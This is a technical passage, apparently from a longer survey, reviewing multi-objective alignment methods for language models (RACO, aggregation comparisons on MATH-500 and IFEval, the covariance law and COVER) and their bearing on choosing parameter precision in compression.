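*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, a method that needs no reward models. RACO computes a separate DPO loss for each objective from ranked pairs of responses. It adds up the gradients using the user's weights, then corrects the result in favour of objectives that would otherwise be neglected. The correction has its own weights, which RACO caps at the user's weight for each objective. If the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction's are 0.3 and 0.7, the cap changes the correction's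 weights to 0.3 and 0.2, which lowers the second objective's share of the correction from 70% to 40%.

Chen and colleagues prove that any point to which RACO training converges is a critical point of the user's weighted loss, where its gradient is zero. Ordinary training on a weighted sum is meant to reach the same kind of point. The theorem shows that RACO optimizes for the user's weights, but not that it finds a better model. Any advantage would have to come from faster progress or a different critical point.

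Tests of RACO on helpfulness and harmlessness used four models with about 4 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those from two other methods, including the plain weighted DPO loss, and gave priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won 53.0% to 76.5% of the time across the eight comparisons. With equal weights, it won 47.0% to 71.1% of the time and fell below half in three of the eight. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 prompts, which would give a standard error of about 5 points.

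When harmlessness had most of the weight, RACO's models tended to be slightly less harmless than those from the other methods but much more helpful. That may be a good trade, but a developer who chose those weights to get the safest model could prefer the plain sum. Chen and colleagues also tuned the strength of RACO's correction for different groups of models, a setting the plain sum doesn't have. As in the older dispute, some of RACO's advantage could come from this extra tuning.

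### Nine methods on the same tasks

The developers of each method mostly chose their own tasks and the methods to compare against. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compares nine methods under the same conditions, including the weighted sum, Lagrange multipliers, Tchebycheff scalarization, MGDA, Nash bargaining and PAMA. The three objectives in its main experiment were accuracy, brevity and clarity on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety and fairness.

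On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, every method except PAMA made answers shorter and clearer, but accuracy fell from an early peak. PAMA failed to learn the task. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, seven of the nine methods improved all three objectives. Only the weighted sum reduced accuracy, and PAMA again failed to learn. PAMA may have failed because, under its rule, a response has an effect only if it does better than expected on all three rewards, but Lu and Jiang didn't test this explanation.

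The weighted sum failed on Qwen3 when Lu and Jiang trained with REINFORCE, but not when they switched to GRPO, a more complex algorithm. Nearly all the methods still reduced accuracy on the two Qwen2.5 models, so the starting model mattered at least as much as the method.

Training on accuracy alone gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base a final accuracy of 0.535, compared with 0.359 for an equally weighted sum of all three objectives. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from combining the objectives, not from unstable training. Yet the objectives' gradients rarely pointed in opposite directions, so a method that only corrects opposing gradients would rarely have had any effect.

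On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the choice of method changed the results dramatically. The three rewards were for following instructions, for length up to 150 words, which stood in for helpfulness, and for brevity:

| Method | Instructions followed | Length | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 0.693 | 0.715 | 0.904 |
| Sum with weights 0.25, 0.55 and 0.20 | 0.612 | 0.993 | 0.957 |
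| Lagrange multipliers | 0.755 | 0.736 | 0.582 |
| Tchebycheff | 0.241 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| MGDA | 0.541 | 1.000 | 0.959 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.674 | 0.628 | 0.961 |
| PAMA | 0.258 | 0.969 | 0.068 |

With Tchebycheff scalarization, the model's answers shrank to a single token. With PAMA, they grew to the maximum length.

The scores for the equally weighted sum add up to 2.31, less than the 2.50 for MGDA or the 2.56 for the unequal weights, even though the equal sum was meant to maximize this total. The totals are only roughly comparable, because the brevity reward compares each answer with the average length of earlier answers in the same training run. But they suggest that the equal sum failed to fully optimize its own target, in addition to striking a different balance between the objectives.

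### When a combined score lowers one of its parts

Lu and Jiang explain how this kind of training can harm an objective with a covariance law. For a small training step of size η,

change in reward m ≈ η × average over prompts of Cov(rₘ, s),

where rₘ is the reward for objective m and s is the combined score. The reward rises if responses with a high combined score also tend to earn more of that reward, and falls if they tend to earn less. For a weighted sum with objective weights λⱼ,

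Cov(rₘ, s) = Σ λⱼ Cov(rₘ, rⱼ).

Suppose two of a model's ten answers are correct, but neither is short or clear. Of the other eight, five are short and five are clear. The accuracy reward has a variance of 0.16 and a covariance of −0.10 with each of the rewards for brevity and clarity. If each reward has a weight of one-third, the weighted sum of these three values is −0.013, so a small fine-tuning step lowers accuracy even though accuracy is one of the objectives. With weights of 0.5 for accuracy and 0.25 for each of the others, the sum is +0.03, and accuracy rises.

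The law applies only to the next small step. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 with the equal sum, although the covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of training prompts. Lu and Jiang suggest that training may also stall when a model rarely produces the best response, but the quantities in this explanation are impractical to compute for modern language models.

The COVER method applies the law by raising an objective's weight whenever the covariance between its reward and the training signal falls below a target. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, COVER raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, averaged over three runs, and reduced the drop from peak accuracy (0.101, down from 0.149). Accuracy's share of the total weight rose from 33% to 74%, and brevity fell from 0.959 to 0.859.

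Lu and Jiang tried six targets above zero, and this result came from the highest. The covariance never reached that target, so the weight on accuracy rose at every step. The experiment doesn't include a sum with a fixed weight of 74% on accuracy, so it can't show whether adjusting the weight during training was better than starting with a high one.

IFEval is a partial test of whether the aggregation method matters. COVER scored 0.714 for following instructions, while a weighted sum with weights fixed at COVER's averages scored 0.676. But COVER scored lower than the fixed-weight sum for length (0.729 against 0.764).

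COVER did not prevent a sudden collapse in a summarization task, where coverage of the reference summary fell from about 0.24 to 0.05 with or without it.

The one experiment with a safety objective could show almost no effect, because the harmlessness reward, which came from a toxic-language classifier, was already 0.999 before training. The reward hardly varied, so its covariance with the training signal stayed near zero, and COVER raised its weight at every step until it made up about 71% of the total. This did no visible harm, but it shows that covariance can be low either because training is neglecting an objective or because the objective cannot improve further.

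### From training to choosing parameters

The weights on the objectives can be adjusted during training in response to interim results, but an engineer who chooses only once which parameters to keep at 16 bits gets no such feedback. The closest equivalent is to choose in stages, testing the model and recalculating the importance scores each time, much as Q-resafe updates its list of safety-critical parameters.

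The covariance law applies to small steps, so it does not carry over directly to choosing whole groups of parameters. In the five-group example, if fairness counts 0.9 times as much as safety, the covariance between the groups' fairness scores and their combined scores is −0.8. In training, that would predict a loss of fairness. Yet the engineer protects A and E, which total 10 points of fairness, more than the average of 8.8 for a random pair.

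GAPO and RACO correct for conflicting gradients. Such corrections have no counterpart here either, because the properties compete for space in the budget rather than over the direction of a change.

The problem of scale also affects fine-tuning, because a safety reward with a wide range can dominate training, just as large safety scores can dominate parameter selection.

Tuning a weighted sum takes much less compute in compression than in fine-tuning. Once the engineer has the importance scores, trying new objective weights only requires recomputing the sum, ranking again, and testing the compressed model. The search would still miss options such as AC, which no weighted sum selects.
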